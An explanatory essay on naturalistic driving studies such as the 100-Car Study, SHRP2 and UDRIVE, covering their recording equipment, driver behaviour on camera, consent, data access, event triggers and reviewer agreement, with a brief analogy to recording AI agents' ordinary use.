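# Naturalistic driving studies: near-crashes, driver distraction and what they offer for logging AI agents

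## What crash records and simulators could not show

A naturalistic driving study records how people drive in everyday life. Researchers fit ordinary people's vehicles with small cameras and sensors, give the drivers no instructions, and record their trips for weeks or months with no experimenter in the car. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran the first large-scale study of this kind, the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, in and around Washington, DC, in the early 2000s. Later studies include SHRP2, a much larger American study named after the second Strategic Highway Research Program, and UDRIVE, a European one.

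Before these studies, road-safety researchers relied mainly on crash records and experiments using test tracks or driving simulators. Tom Dingus, the institute's director, called the data available until then "pretty limited" in Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005). Crash records cover real accidents but contain little about the seconds before them. Experimenters can measure those seconds very closely, but not under ordinary driving conditions.

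### Police reports and crash investigations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal agency for road safety, describes two national crash databases from the 1990s and early 2000s. The General Estimates System held data from a sample of police crash reports. The Crashworthiness Data System held more detailed findings on a sample of police-reported crashes.

The evidence in crash records starts with a police officer who arrives after the event. Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006) explain in *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* that an officer would mark a driver as distracted or inattentive only if the driver admitted it or an eyewitness had seen it. Dingus, Klauer and colleagues (2006) add in *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, Phase II*, the project's main report, that many drivers do not remember a fast sequence of events. Some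 are injured or in shock, and some hide what happened out of embarrassment or fear of prosecution.

The police never learn of many small collisions. NHTSA notes that drivers may be too embarrassed to admit to them or may fear higher insurance costs. The 100-Car team counted 82 crashes in its own cars, but the police learned of only 15.

Even with better reporting, a crash database would still contain only crashes. Suppose a quarter of the drivers in it had been eating or using a phone. If a quarter of all drivers are doing the same at any given moment, the figure is no sign that these activities are dangerous. To judge the risk, a researcher also needs to know how often people eat or use a phone while driving without crashing, which police reports don't record.

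### Where the figure of 25 to 30 percent came from

According to Klauer and colleagues, the standing estimate before the 100-Car Study was that inattention contributed to about 25 to 30 percent of crashes. They take this from *The Role of Driver Inattention in Crashes* (Wang, Knipling and Goodman, 1996), which gives a figure of 25.6 percent. They also say the estimate rests on reports that police officers filled in at the scene. That description understates the evidence, because Wang and colleagues used the Crashworthiness Data System, to which NHTSA had added an item on driver distraction and inattention in 1995.

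Twenty-four field teams collected data for that system on about 5,000 crashes a year, each severe enough that a vehicle needed towing. For each crash, investigators read the police report, inspected the site and the vehicles, reconstructed the vehicles' paths, interviewed drivers and reviewed medical records. The 1995 file contained 4,536 crashes, weighted to represent about 2.6 million nationwide. Only about a third of police-reported crashes were severe enough to qualify, so the data do not represent crashes in general.

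The 25.6 percent is made up of crashes involving distraction (13.3 percent), drivers who "looked but did not see" (9.7 percent), and sleepy or sleeping drivers (2.6 percent). Wang and colleagues counted a crash as involving inattention if any driver was inattentive, and as "attentive" only if all drivers were attentive. They classified 28.4 percent of crashes as attentive and the remaining 46 percent as unknown.

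With that many unknowns, the estimate is closer to a minimum than to a best guess. The share of crashes involving inattention would be about 47 percent if the unknown crashes divided in the same proportions as the known ones, and about 72 percent if inattention played a part in all of them. Wang and colleagues chose not to allocate the unknown crashes proportionally, because they saw no basis for assuming that these resembled the known ones, and they called their figure conservative. However, they also treated any driver inattention as a principal cause of the crash, which would raise the estimate.

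The "attentive" label was also questionable. Nearly half of the drivers given it had made no attempt to avoid the collision. Some may have had no time, but Wang and colleagues suspected that the label also covered drivers who were lost in thought, since the investigators' form had no separate entry for daydreaming.

Other studies, using other methods, had reached very different numbers. Wang and colleagues cite an in-depth Indiana study from 1979 in which 56 percent of crashes involved a failure to recognise the hazard, a broad category that included poor lookout as well as daydreaming and distraction. Researchers who searched the narratives in North Carolina police reports for signs of inattention or distraction found them in only 1.5 percent of crashes. Part of this gap comes from differences in definition. Much of the rest probably comes from the police forms. Wang and colleagues concluded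 that officers will badly under-report distraction where the form has no specific entry for it. They also wrote that even the most careful investigator is reconstructing the crash afterwards, with no "instant replays".

### Test tracks and simulators

Experiments, unlike crash records, capture the driving as it happens. In a typical distraction experiment, a volunteer drives a simulator, or a real car on a closed track, while doing something else, such as dialling a number. The experimenter measures how quickly the volunteer reacts, how far the car wanders in its lane, and the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until impact if nothing changes. Because the conditions are the same for everyone, the experimenter can compare two phones or two dashboard designs fairly.

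A simulator experiment might show that dialling delays braking by half a second, but not how many more collisions that delay would cause on real roads. Dingus and colleagues argue that the experimental methods of the time could rank devices or situations by relative safety, but could not predict how a safety device or a change of policy would affect the crash rate, because the link between the laboratory measure and crashes was unproven. Klauer and colleagues similarly say that researchers knew inattention changed driving performance, but largely did not know how much it raised the risk of a crash.

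Dingus and colleagues point out that people are often more alert and careful in a simulator, or with a researcher in the passenger seat, than when they drive alone in their own cars. In company, people tone down the behaviour that researchers most want to study, such as driving while half asleep, tailgating and taking risks.

The experimenter also usually decides when the volunteer dials. On the road, drivers decide for themselves and may wait for a red light or an empty stretch. Such an experiment can therefore show how dialling affects a driver, but not how often drivers dial or in what conditions they choose to. Klauer and colleagues list both among the questions that still needed answers.

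By then, some car makers had begun to install event data recorders, which store information about the vehicle's motion that investigators can use after a crash. These could show that a car had not slowed down, but not that its driver was looking for something on the floor. A naturalistic study adds cameras and keeps recording when there is no crash.

### Six terms and one drive home

An example introduces the basic vocabulary. A commuter has let researchers put cameras and sensors in her car. One evening she is following a delivery van along a suburban road. While she is reaching into a bag on the passenger seat for a sandwich, the van stops.

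Her trip is part of a *naturalistic driving study*, so nobody told her which road to take or asked her to eat while driving. UDRIVE's *Final publishable summary report* (2017) defines such a study as one that uses unobtrusive equipment to observe the driver, the vehicle and the surroundings in detail during everyday trips, without experimental control.

Dingus and colleagues define a *crash* as any contact with an object, moving or fixed and at any speed, that measurably transfers or dissipates kinetic energy. It is a crash if her car gently bumps the van, and it can also be one if she swerves around the van and hits the kerb. This definition is much broader than the everyday meaning, and broader than anything in the police files.

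Suppose instead that she looks up just in time, brakes hard and stops a metre short. This is a *near-crash*, an event in which someone has to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre, close to the vehicle's limits, to avoid a crash. The National Academies' *Analysis of Existing Data* (2012) gives as examples braking harder than 0.5 g, which takes about 18 kilometres per hour off a car's speed every second, and steering that produces more than 0.4 g sideways. It is also a near-crash if she stops comfortably but the driver behind has to brake violently to avoid hitting her. Such thresholds are guides, and Klauer and colleagues describe the classification as a subjective judgment.

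If she looks up a second earlier and brakes harder than she normally would, but well within what the car can do, the event is an *incident*. The 100-Car researchers also classed extremely close passes as incidents when nobody reacted, apparently because nobody noticed. If she drifts to within a few centimetres of a parked car without noticing while feeling for the sandwich, that is an incident too.

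To find this moment among hundreds of hours of uneventful driving, the researchers use a *trigger*, a pattern in the sensor data, such as hard braking, that marks a stretch of recording for human review. In the 100-Car Study, the clip copied for review lasted 90 seconds, 60 from before the pattern and 30 from after it. A trained reviewer then watched the clip and decided whether it contained a crash, a near-crash, an incident or nothing of interest. If the commuter had braked just as hard for a traffic light with no one near her, the same trigger could have fired, and the reviewer would have discarded the clip.

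When a driver eats a sandwich at the wheel and nothing happens, crash databases have no record of it. In a naturalistic driving study, a few seconds of that trip may still be analysed as a *baseline epoch*, a short stretch of driving that researchers pick without regard to triggers, to measure how common a behaviour is when nothing goes wrong. Klauer and colleagues drew 20,000 of these epochs, each six seconds long.

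### From a pilot in Virginia to six European countries

UDRIVE dates the method to the late 1990s and attributes its rise to cheap cameras, larger storage and better image processing. The Virginia institute began working towards it earlier. Dingus and colleagues describe the 100-Car recorder as the seventh generation of a system developed over 15 years. Earlier generations were used in other road-safety research, including studies of driver fatigue in trucks fitted with instruments.

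NHTSA and the Virginia Department of Transportation commissioned the 100-Car Study, and its main report covers August 2001 to March 2005. *The 100 Car Naturalistic Driving Study, Phase 1* (Neale, Klauer and colleagues, 2002) set out the experimental design. Recording began in 2003, according to NSTSCE, a road-safety research centre, and lasted 12 to 13 months for each car. The two main reports appeared in April 2006. By then the team had almost 43,000 hours of driving by 241 people, all from a single metropolitan area. Dingus and colleagues regarded the study as a pilot and hoped a larger successor would capture perhaps 2,000 crashes.

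SHRP2 was that successor, and recorded driving between 2010 and 2013. Yannis, in *Special Issue on Naturalistic Driving Research*, reports that it covered more than 3,500 drivers at six American sites. Teams in Canada and Australia used the same systems to record 149 and 352 drivers, respectively.

UDRIVE was Europe's first large naturalistic driving study. Its *Overview of the Data Collection* (2017) describes a 56-month project, co-funded by the European Commission, with about two years of recording in France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Spain. The final sample was 192 car drivers, 48 truck drivers and 47 motorcyclists, all using the same recorder. Yannis gives the total as about 400 vehicle-years, roughly four times that of the 100-Car Study. The researchers also had broader aims, such as learning how driving style affects fuel use and emissions, and how drivers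 behave around pedestrians and cyclists.

UDRIVE reports large differences between countries in how much drivers did things unrelated to driving, such as phoning or eating, so a rate measured among commuters near Washington is a poor guide to drivers in Poland or Spain. It also reports that very few car drivers in the four countries compared checked their blind spot when turning at junctions and roundabouts, where a cyclist may be alongside, and that the proportion varied a good deal between countries. Most of those missed checks presumably hurt nobody, so a crash database would not record them, and a driver might well have checked if an examiner had been in the car.

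People who run long trials of AI agents have reason to look at this method. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or email, and some agents now work for hours or days with little supervision. Anyone who wants to know how agents go wrong can collect reports of failures that somebody noticed, or run tests in artificial environments. These approaches probably have the same gaps as crash records and driving simulators. A harmless mistake may never be reported, and a test that provokes a mistake doesn't show how often an agent would make it in ordinary use. Ordinary use is easier to record for agents than it was for cars, since an agent's inputs, outputs and actions already pass through software that can store them.

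## How the cars recorded everything, and whether drivers behaved normally

Drivers in the 100-Car Study could see little of the equipment. The computer was in the boot, under the rear shelf. A small box with a push button sat above the rear-view mirror, and the licence plates were plastic. Engineers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) designed the system to need nothing from the driver. It switched on with the ignition, took about 90 seconds to start up, and then recorded until the driver turned the ignition off.

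Dingus and colleagues recorded continuously, rather than saving only the moments that looked dangerous, because they did not yet know which sensor readings would identify those moments. If they had set triggers in advance, they would have permanently lost any event that did not activate one.

### The recorder

Five cameras recorded the video. One filmed the driver's face and the view along the left side of the car. It sat behind smoked plastic in the box above the mirror. Three more filmed the road ahead, the road behind and the right side. The fifth filmed the driver's hands, feet and instrument panel from over the shoulder. Infrared lamps lit the cabin at night.

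To store weeks of video from five channels, the cars compressed it heavily, which left about 7.5 distinct frames per second at modest resolution. Reviewers could still usually tell where a driver was looking, although darkness and sun glare made this harder. They could not read speed-limit signs, had great difficulty spotting potholes, and sometimes could not identify objects inside the car.

The other sensors recorded how the car was being driven and what was around it. A link to the car's electronic network supplied the speed, throttle position and use of the brakes and indicators. Accelerometers measured braking, acceleration and sideways force, and a gyroscope measured how fast the car was turning. Radar units at the front and rear each tracked up to seven objects, measuring their distance and how quickly it was changing. A GPS receiver logged the car's position, and software estimated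 its place in the lane from the forward camera's picture. Another unit could detect the sharp jolt of a severe crash and call a dispatcher.

VTTI hid the radar behind the license plates so that other drivers would not see it. Its signal could not pass through metal, so VTTI had the state's Department of Motor Vehicles make plastic plates, along with a letter confirming that the car was part of a study. The plates broke easily, and most crashes, even fairly minor ones, damaged or destroyed the radar.

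The push button let drivers flag an event themselves. Pressing it also turned on a microphone so they could describe what had just happened. The system recorded no sound at any other time.

Each group of sensors had its own small processor and worked independently. If the front radar failed, the researchers lost the distance to the car ahead but kept the video, speed and braking data. Some sensors overlapped on purpose so that one could partly replace another. But all the sensors depended on one central computer, which ran Windows 98. A power failure or system crash could keep it from restarting. Sometimes it recorded until the hard drive was full, which also kept it from restarting.

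### Chase vehicles and duplicate copies

The hard drive could hold several weeks of driving. To empty it, staff drove out in "chase vehicles". They phoned the car's computer to get its position and used a map on a laptop to find the parked car. They then plugged a cable into a socket near the rear licence plate and copied the data, usually without needing to speak to the driver. They learned the drivers' regular schedules, often worked in the evening, and gave priority to the cars with the most data to copy.

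After each download the staff checked the files and copied them to DVDs. One copy stayed in northern Virginia and another went to the institute in Blacksburg, where the team put the stretches of interest on a server. They erased the data from the car only after all this was done. They had to keep at least two copies at all times, because they couldn't record a year of someone's ordinary driving again if a disc went missing. The final data filled 1,361 DVDs, a total of 6.4 terabytes.

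### The drivers

The study stayed within the Washington metropolitan area so that staff could reach every car, and because Dingus and colleagues expected more crashes there than on rural roads. They recruited commuters with classified advertisements and flyers left on cars. Seventy-eight of the cars belonged to their drivers, who received $125 a month. The other 22 were leased cars that participants could use for free. Both groups received a bonus at the end.

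The equipment needed custom-made brackets, so the team limited the study to six car models. Few young people drove one of these models, and the leased cars went to drivers under 30 who did not. This made it harder to compare leased cars with private ones, because all the leased-car drivers were under 30.

The study had 109 primary drivers for its 100 cars because some drivers had to be replaced. One moved away, another was arrested, and a third had three crashes in a leased car, after which the university no longer wanted to insure that driver. Another 132 people, mostly family and friends, drove the cars occasionally.

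To capture as many crashes and near-crashes as possible, the team looked for young people and people who drove a lot, rather than a representative sample of American drivers. They wanted 60 percent of the drivers to be under 25 but reached only 34 percent, because people who commute long distances tend to be older. More than three-quarters of the participants had said they drove over 15,000 miles a year, but only about 30 percent covered that distance during the study. For at least one driver, gaps in the recording explain some of the shortfall.

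Even so, the group was younger than drivers in general and drove mostly in urban and suburban traffic. That helps researchers who want many events to examine, but it makes the number of events per driver a poor estimate for the country. Some subgroups were also tiny. Only four of the primary drivers were women aged 35 to 44, and one of them had four crashes and 56 near-crashes, so any rate for that group depends heavily on her.

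### What the equipment missed

The researchers had complete data for only 69 of the 82 crashes. Some of the other 13 happened during the 90-second start-up, and others had gaps for reasons such as a failed camera. The start-up losses all come from the beginning of a trip, when people are often leaving driveways and parking spaces, so they are not a random sample. The researchers may also have missed some start-up crashes entirely, because a light bump in those 90 seconds would leave no recording and the driver might never mention it.

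Dingus and colleagues also estimated how often a car was running with something broken. They counted 268 minor failures, such as the loss of a single data channel, over 4,554 vehicle-weeks, where one vehicle-week is one car in the study for one week. They assumed that each failure lasted three weeks, about one to notice it and two to repair it:

268 failures × 3 weeks = 804 vehicle-weeks with incomplete data

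804 ÷ 4,554 = 17.7 percent

They treat 17.7 percent as an upper limit, since many repairs took less than three weeks. The sum also counts a week twice if two sensors in the same car were broken at once. The other sensors in the car normally kept working, so the figure doesn't mean that 17.7 percent of the data was lost. Video was the least reliable part, with 97 of the minor failures.

A separate count covers 139 more serious failures that caused significant loss of data, about half of them in the recording software. Under the same three-week assumption, they affected roughly 9 percent of vehicle-weeks. This figure is more relevant for estimating how much driving the study failed to capture.

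### Did drivers forget the cameras?

A complete recording is of limited use if people drive differently because of it. Dingus and colleagues write that there is "every indication" that drivers soon disregarded the equipment. *An Overview of the 100-Car Naturalistic Study and Findings*, by Neale, Dingus and colleagues, makes the same claim, citing recorded behavior that included severe fatigue, aggressive driving and traffic violations.

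These recordings show that some drivers behaved badly even on camera. The cameras may still have changed how people drove, since someone who tailgates on camera might tailgate more often without one. A direct test would compare the same people's driving with and without recording, but the researchers had no data on unrecorded driving.

If drivers are careful at first and then forget the cameras, crashes, near-crashes and incidents should be rare at first and become more frequent. Dingus and colleagues tested this over the first 50 hours of driving, using the average of hours 41 to 50 as the normal level. To keep age from distorting the result, they compared young drivers of leased cars with young drivers of private cars. Each group had about 25 drivers in the year-long version of this comparison.

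Both groups seemed to drive very carefully in the first hour, but the effect appeared to wear off. The data weren't broken down by minute, so the change could have come after five minutes or near the end of the hour. The number of events showed no appreciable trend over the year.

A smaller comparison, reported by Lee, Dingus and colleagues in *Naturalistic Data Collection of Driver Performance in Familiar and Unfamiliar Vehicles*, followed the same drivers from one car to another. After 12 months, 22 private-car drivers received leased cars for another four weeks. Six of them had data for each of the first ten hours in both cars. These six had no events in the first hour in either car, but over the full ten hours they had nine events in their own cars and 18 in the leased ones.

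The absence of events in the first hours is weak evidence that people are more careful at the start, although Dingus and colleagues take it as support for that idea. If each of the 27 events had been equally likely to fall in any of the ten hours, there would be about a 6 percent chance that none fell in the first. Even that calculation treats the events as independent, but the four youngest of the six drivers accounted for 24 of them.

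It is also unclear why the drivers were careful. The cameras were new to them when they began driving their own cars with the equipment installed. By the time they moved to the leased cars, they had driven with cameras for a year but had to get used to a different car. They may therefore have been careful in the first hour more because the brakes and mirrors were unfamiliar than because they were being filmed.

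The most persistent difference was that young drivers in leased cars had more events throughout the year than those in private cars. Dingus and colleagues report a relative risk (where 1 means no difference) above 1 in every period and sometimes above 1.5, but the 95 percent confidence intervals extended below 1, so the data are also compatible with no effect. They concede that the differences are probably not statistically significant, but stress that the direction was always the same. That consistency is weak evidence because largely the same people supplied the data in every period, so a few risky drivers in the leased group would raise its count week after week.

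Comparing each switch driver's record in the two cars avoids this problem, and the younger ones again had more events in the leased car. But they all drove the leased car second. The researchers compared the first four weeks in it with the first four weeks in the private car, when the cameras were still new, so early caution could have lowered the private-car figure. Dingus and colleagues suggest that people took more risks in cars they did not own because they were not responsible for repairs or insurance. If they are right, the study did change how some people drove, by lending them cars rather than by recording them.

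The comparisons give some reason to doubt that drivers were on guard for weeks or months and then relaxed. Drivers may have been more careful in the first hour, but that would matter little because the study recorded roughly 400 hours per car. The comparisons cannot rule out that drivers were slightly more restrained all year, because that would produce no trend. They also count only events, so they could miss a driver who braked hard as often as before but was less willing to pick up a phone in front of a camera.

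### Consent, passengers and borrowed cars

Before recording began, a researcher met each primary driver, explained the study and obtained informed consent. The researcher described it as an investigation of traffic in northern Virginia, which was accurate but gave little hint that researchers would count drivers' glances and phone calls.

The cameras were likely to record people breaking the law or causing a crash, so the team obtained a Certificate of Confidentiality from the National Institute of Mental Health, a US government research institute. The certificate was meant to stop anyone from subpoenaing the recordings and using them against a participant in court.

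To get the certificate, the team had to record less than it had planned. It had wanted to film the whole cabin and record sound continuously, to study how passengers distract drivers. Administrators at the institute wanted protection for everyone the equipment might record, including passengers. The team thought it unworkable to collect a signed form from everyone who got into a car over a year, and a notice inside the car would have kept reminding the driver of the cameras. So the team chose camera angles that showed only the driver, and recorded sound only when the driver pressed the button. The study therefore provides less information about passengers than its designers had hoped.

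In the 100-Car Study, the cameras also filmed family members and friends who borrowed the cars, even though these drivers had not gone through the enrolment meeting. The team kept data on their driving but had no demographic information about them, so any analysis by age or sex covers only the 109 primary drivers.

According to a presentation by VTTI, Virginia Tech's ethics board agreed to waive consent for collecting SHRP2 data on drivers who had not enrolled. The National Academy of Sciences' board then required the researchers to delete those data. But the system starts recording before anyone knows who is driving, so VTTI asked for the Certificate of Confidentiality to cover the recordings until the driver was identified. It had not received an answer when it gave the presentation.

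SHRP2 adopted a compromise for passengers that the 100-Car team had not used. VTTI's *DAS installation*, which describes the recording system, lists a blurred still picture of the cabin alongside the continuous video of the driver. This let researchers learn something about who else was in the car without having a recognisable image of them.

### Who may watch the video

People can still be recognized from film of their faces after their names are removed. The 100-Car team distorted the driver's face even in the single frames printed in their reports. Neale and colleagues planned to put the first database of events on the internet so other researchers could use the coded descriptions of what had happened.

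SHRP2 has a more formal system, which restricts access more tightly as the risk of identifying someone rises. In its plans for the data, VTTI distinguished information that could be made openly available, information that might identify a person when combined with other data, and information that identifies a person directly. The last group includes video of faces, as well as GPS tracks, which can reveal where someone lives. Connected Automated Driving, a European website on automated driving, reports that researchers can use SHRP2's video and GPS data only inside a secure enclave, a controlled facility at VTTI.

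The Transportation Research Board (TRB), which managed SHRP2, offers four kinds of licence, according to its *How do I get access to the Safety Data?* One covers only the project's website. Another lets researchers export data without identifying information. Under a third, they visit the enclave, watch the video there and take away only results that identify nobody. The fourth lets them run an algorithm within the database. Applicants must specify the data they want and provide ethics board approval, institutional signatures and a data security plan.

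Researchers have used the data despite these rules. Two years after SHRP2 opened to other researchers, there were 174 active licences and 20 to 30 requests a month. But working in the enclave takes practice. *Lessons learned from naturalistic driving data processing* describes a project on pedestrian crossings that processed 15,379 videos there in one month. According to the paper, first-time visitors may struggle with the software and with finding the right camera view and frames, and they cannot take the footage home to finish their work.

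## Finding rare events: automatic triggers and human review

The 100-Car Study recorded almost 43,000 hours of driving, nearly all of it uneventful. Watching it all at normal speed would have taken one person about 20 years at 40 hours a week. Dingus and colleagues therefore used software to pick out stretches that might contain a crash, near-crash or incident, and hired graduate students to review them.

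### Setting the triggers

Because the cars had recorded everything, the team could choose its triggers after looking at real driving. It started when about 10 percent of the expected data had arrived. It first set each trigger loosely enough to catch almost every real event, though this also caught many false ones. Reviewers watched each marked clip and labelled it valid or invalid. The team then tightened the setting slightly, counted how many valid and invalid clips it would lose, and repeated this until it found an acceptable balance.

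Suppose a braking threshold of 0.3 g flags 1,000 clips for review, and 100 of them show real events. Raising the threshold to 0.4 g leaves 500 clips, 96 of them with real events, so reviewers do half the work and miss four events. Raising it to 0.5 g leaves 200 clips, but only 70 show real events, so reviewers miss 30.

The team wanted to miss fewer than 10 percent of valid events while keeping false alarms below 30 percent, but it could not do both. Its expectations came largely from earlier research on long-haul trucks, and car drivers turned out to vary much more in how they brake, accelerate and steer. The team chose to keep misses low and accept many false alarms.

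This procedure measures misses only among events that the loosest setting flagged. Reviewers never watched events too mild to activate that setting, so those events were not counted.

Most of the triggers use acceleration, time-to-collision or both. The team measured acceleration in *g*, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. In its simplest form, time-to-collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing, so a 20-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second gives 4 seconds. The 100-Car software also allowed for acceleration. If the car ahead is braking so that the closing speed rises by 3 metres per second every second, the same gap closes in about 2.3 seconds.

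The table gives the final settings, the share of all valid events that each trigger detected, and the share of its detections that were false.

| Trigger | Setting | Valid events detected | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking or acceleration | 0.6 g or more, or 0.5 g or more with a forward time-to-collision of 4 seconds or less | 44.7% | 66.4% |
| Closing on the vehicle ahead | Time-to-collision of 4 seconds or less, with braking of at least 0.5 g, or of 0.4 to 0.5 g and a gap of no more than 100 feet (30 m) | 56.5% | 86.4% |
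| Vehicle closing from behind | Time-to-collision of 2 seconds or less, a gap of no more than 50 feet (15 m), and the following vehicle accelerating or braking at more than 0.3 g | 4.6% | 59.9% |
| Swerve | Turning at 4 degrees per second one way and then the other, returning to the original heading within 3 seconds | 21.7% | 91.1% |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.7 g or more | 3.5% | 91.3% |
| Driver's button | Any press | 8.4% | 69.9% |

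Another chapter of the main report lists slightly different values for a few of these settings, such as 0.52 g for braking alone. The detection rates add up to more than 100 percent because a single event could activate several triggers.

Drivers used the button to flag only 8.4 percent of the valid events, so a system that relied on their reports would have missed most of them. About 70 percent of the events they flagged were invalid, and some drivers pressed the button to point out things unrelated to the study.

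Later researchers have used other thresholds. *Patterns of near-crash events in a naturalistic driving dataset* (Kong, Das and colleagues, 2020) reports that published braking thresholds range from 0.45 g to 0.75 g. SHRP2 used 0.65 g in its initial screening, and a later analysis of SHRP2 and Canadian data suggested that 0.75 g would work better.

### The yield and the labour

The reviewers watched more than 110,000 marked clips and kept 10,548. Of these, 1,423 were "non-conflicts", in which someone drove unsafely, for example by tailgating or looking away for too long, but no conflict followed. The other 9,125 were crashes, near-crashes and incidents, or about one for every 12 clips watched.

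Dingus and colleagues report that a trained reviewer could check about 50 clips an hour for a valid conflict. For full coding, they had planned on about four events an hour. At those speeds the work comes to:

110,000 clips ÷ 50 = 2,200 hours of checking

9,125 events ÷ 4 = about 2,280 hours of coding

The total of about 4,480 hours is a little over two years of full-time work for one person, and about a tenth of the time needed to watch all the driving. The estimate is rough because incidents required less detail than near-crashes, and it leaves out training and meetings. At fifty clips an hour, reviewers had 72 seconds for each 90-second clip, so they must have skipped or sped through parts.

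Reviewers spent about a minute on each false alarm, compared with 15 minutes coding a real event. This made loose triggers practical, although false alarms still took up nearly half of the total review time.

### How reviewers classified an event

New reviewers practised alongside a trained colleague, then worked alone under supervision. Once they were working independently, they attended weekly meetings about difficult cases and spent half an hour a week checking their own or each other's work. The two managers coded all the crashes and near-crashes themselves.

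Reviewers judged how serious an event was with a decision tree, which started with whether the people involved were aware of the danger. If they were unaware and took no evasive action, contact counted as a crash and an extremely close pass without contact counted as an incident.

If someone was aware of the danger, the reviewer judged whether that person had to act to avoid a crash. The event was a near-crash if a rapid manoeuvre was necessary and succeeded, and an incident if a milder response was appropriate but not strictly necessary. If either response failed, the event was a crash. If no evasive action was needed, it was a non-conflict.

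The sensors could measure how hard a driver braked, but the reviewer had to judge whether the driver had noticed the danger and whether the braking was necessary. An incident required a stronger response than was normal for that driver, so someone who usually braked hard had to brake even harder for the event to count as an incident.

The reviewer then coded the sequence of events. For the commuter reaching for her sandwich, the manoeuvre before the event would be driving straight ahead. The "precipitating factor", which starts the sequence, would be a vehicle ahead that slowed and stopped. Reaching for an object would be a contributing factor, and braking would be the evasive manoeuvre. Reviewers also recorded the weather, traffic and road type, and wrote a short account of what happened. Many of the categories came from national crash databases and Virginia police forms, so that researchers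 could compare the events with official crash data.

Reaching for a sandwich counted as a cause only if it happened at the start of the conflict or within three seconds of it, and the reviewer judged that it contributed, for example by making the driver react late. For crashes and near-crashes, the team also went through the video to record where the driver was looking, which could reveal short glances that the first review had missed. The team did not do this for incidents, so their inattention figures are not directly comparable with those for crashes and near-crashes.

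### How often reviewers agreed

In the last three months of the review, the team gave 14 reviewers three tests of 20 events each. The reviewers decided whether each event was valid, and their answers matched those of experts 88.4 percent of the time on average. The weakest reviewer agreed with the experts on 65 percent of the first test and 78 percent of the third, while several others scored 100 percent on at least one test.

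Percentage agreement can look impressive when one answer is much more common than the other. If two reviewers each reject 90 percent of clips at random, they will both reject 81 percent and both accept 1 percent, and so agree on 82 percent without using any judgment. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

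A kappa of 0 means that reviewers agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. In the example, 88 percent agreement would give a kappa of only 0.33. If each reviewer had accepted half of the clips, the same 88 percent would give 0.76.

The 100-Car reviewers had a kappa of 0.65, which means their agreement achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance. Dingus and colleagues call this somewhat low but think it understates the true agreement, because the task was subjective and many people took part. They also report that reviewers were almost perfectly consistent with themselves, but the evidence for this is weak because it rests on six repeated events, three shared by the first and second tests and three by the second and third.

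Even a low error rate could matter, because the reviewers had about 100,000 invalid clips to reject. If they had wrongly accepted 2 percent, they would have added 2,000 false events, more than a fifth of the final list. The 88.4 percent does not show how many errors were wrong acceptances and how many were wrong rejections. The managers could correct a false near-crash when they coded it, but they would not normally see a real one that a reviewer had rejected.

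### Why sensor data alone failed

Near-crashes and ordinary driving often produced almost identical readings, so the team could not define a near-crash by numbers alone, as it had hoped. Dingus and colleagues give the example of a "flying pass", in which a driver quickly approaches a line of stopped cars, then moves as planned into an empty turning lane. The gap is short and closing fast, just as in a near-crash, but the video shows an alert driver taking very little risk.

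The radar also made errors. On a bend, it could register a guardrail or a vehicle in another lane as an obstacle ahead. In one crash, a driver swerved, clipped the corner of the car in front and hit a telephone pole. By the time of impact, the other car had left the radar's field of view, and the radar had not detected the pole in time.

To measure the problem, the team tested three rules based on the gap and the closing speed. It used 301 crashes and near-crashes involving a vehicle ahead, and 6,186 invalid events that had activated similar triggers. The loosest rule caught 97 percent of both the valid and the invalid events, so it was useless for separating them. The best caught 74 percent of the valid events and 20 percent of the invalid ones. The invalid events were the hardest cases from the study, so any of the rules would have done better on typical driving.

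Adding a requirement for braking above 0.5 g cut the false alarms from 20 percent to about 1 percent. But the rule then caught only 52 percent of the valid events and five of the 11 crashes. One likely reason is that a driver who doesn't notice the car ahead may not brake before hitting it.

The number of near-crashes a study counts can depend heavily on human review. Kong and colleagues, who left it out, used recordings from 92 vehicles in Michigan and counted braking of 0.45 g or more as a near-crash if there was a vehicle close ahead. They found 957 in about 35,000 miles, or one every 37 miles, while the 100-Car Study found one about every 2,700 miles. Differences in drivers and roads are unlikely to explain a gap of more than seventyfold. Most of the Michigan events were probably hard stops that a reviewer would not have called near-crashes, and some may have been sensor errors.

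Crashes were easier to find because they often produced a spike above 1 g, and the team learned of some from drivers or from the staff who collected the data. However, 49 of the 82 known crashes were low-force contacts, such as hitting a kerb, so others like them may have gone unnoticed.

### How many flagged clips are real?

The team next tried to combine the sensor readings using discriminant analysis, a statistical method that uses many measurements to assign each case to the group it most resembles. The measurements came from eight seconds around each trigger and included speed, braking, turning and time-to-collision.

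The first attempt, on ordinary cars and all types of event, caught only 45 percent of the valid events. When the team limited the method to crashes and near-crashes with a vehicle ahead and adjusted it to each driver's usual braking, it caught 71.9 percent of valid events and let through 20.2 percent of invalid ones.

This sounds as if most of the events it flagged would be real. But invalid clips were far more common to begin with. If 8.3 percent of clips are valid, as in the study as a whole, then for every 1,000 clips:

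| | Valid | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clips | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 60 | 185 | 245 |
| Not flagged | 23 | 732 | 755 |

Only 60 of the 245 flagged clips, or 24 percent, show valid events. A reviewer could check the flagged clips in about five hours instead of the 20 needed for all 1,000, but would never see 23 of the 83 valid events.

The example makes the classifier look better than it was. The 8.3 percent includes incidents, but the classifier was designed only for crashes and near-crashes, which made up about 0.75 percent of the clips. If only crashes and near-crashes count, fewer than 3 percent of the flagged clips would be valid.

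The 71.9 percent also leaves out the 147 of 364 valid events that the team's filter removed before the classifier ran. The classifier caught 71.9 percent of the remaining 217, or about 156, which is 43 percent of the original 364. The filter also removed many invalid events, so about a quarter of the flagged clips in the first example would still be real.

Dingus and colleagues predicted that a larger study of 5,000 cars could capture almost 50,000 of 65,000 near-crashes, apparently by applying the 72 percent figure to all of them. At 43 percent, the study would capture about 28,000.

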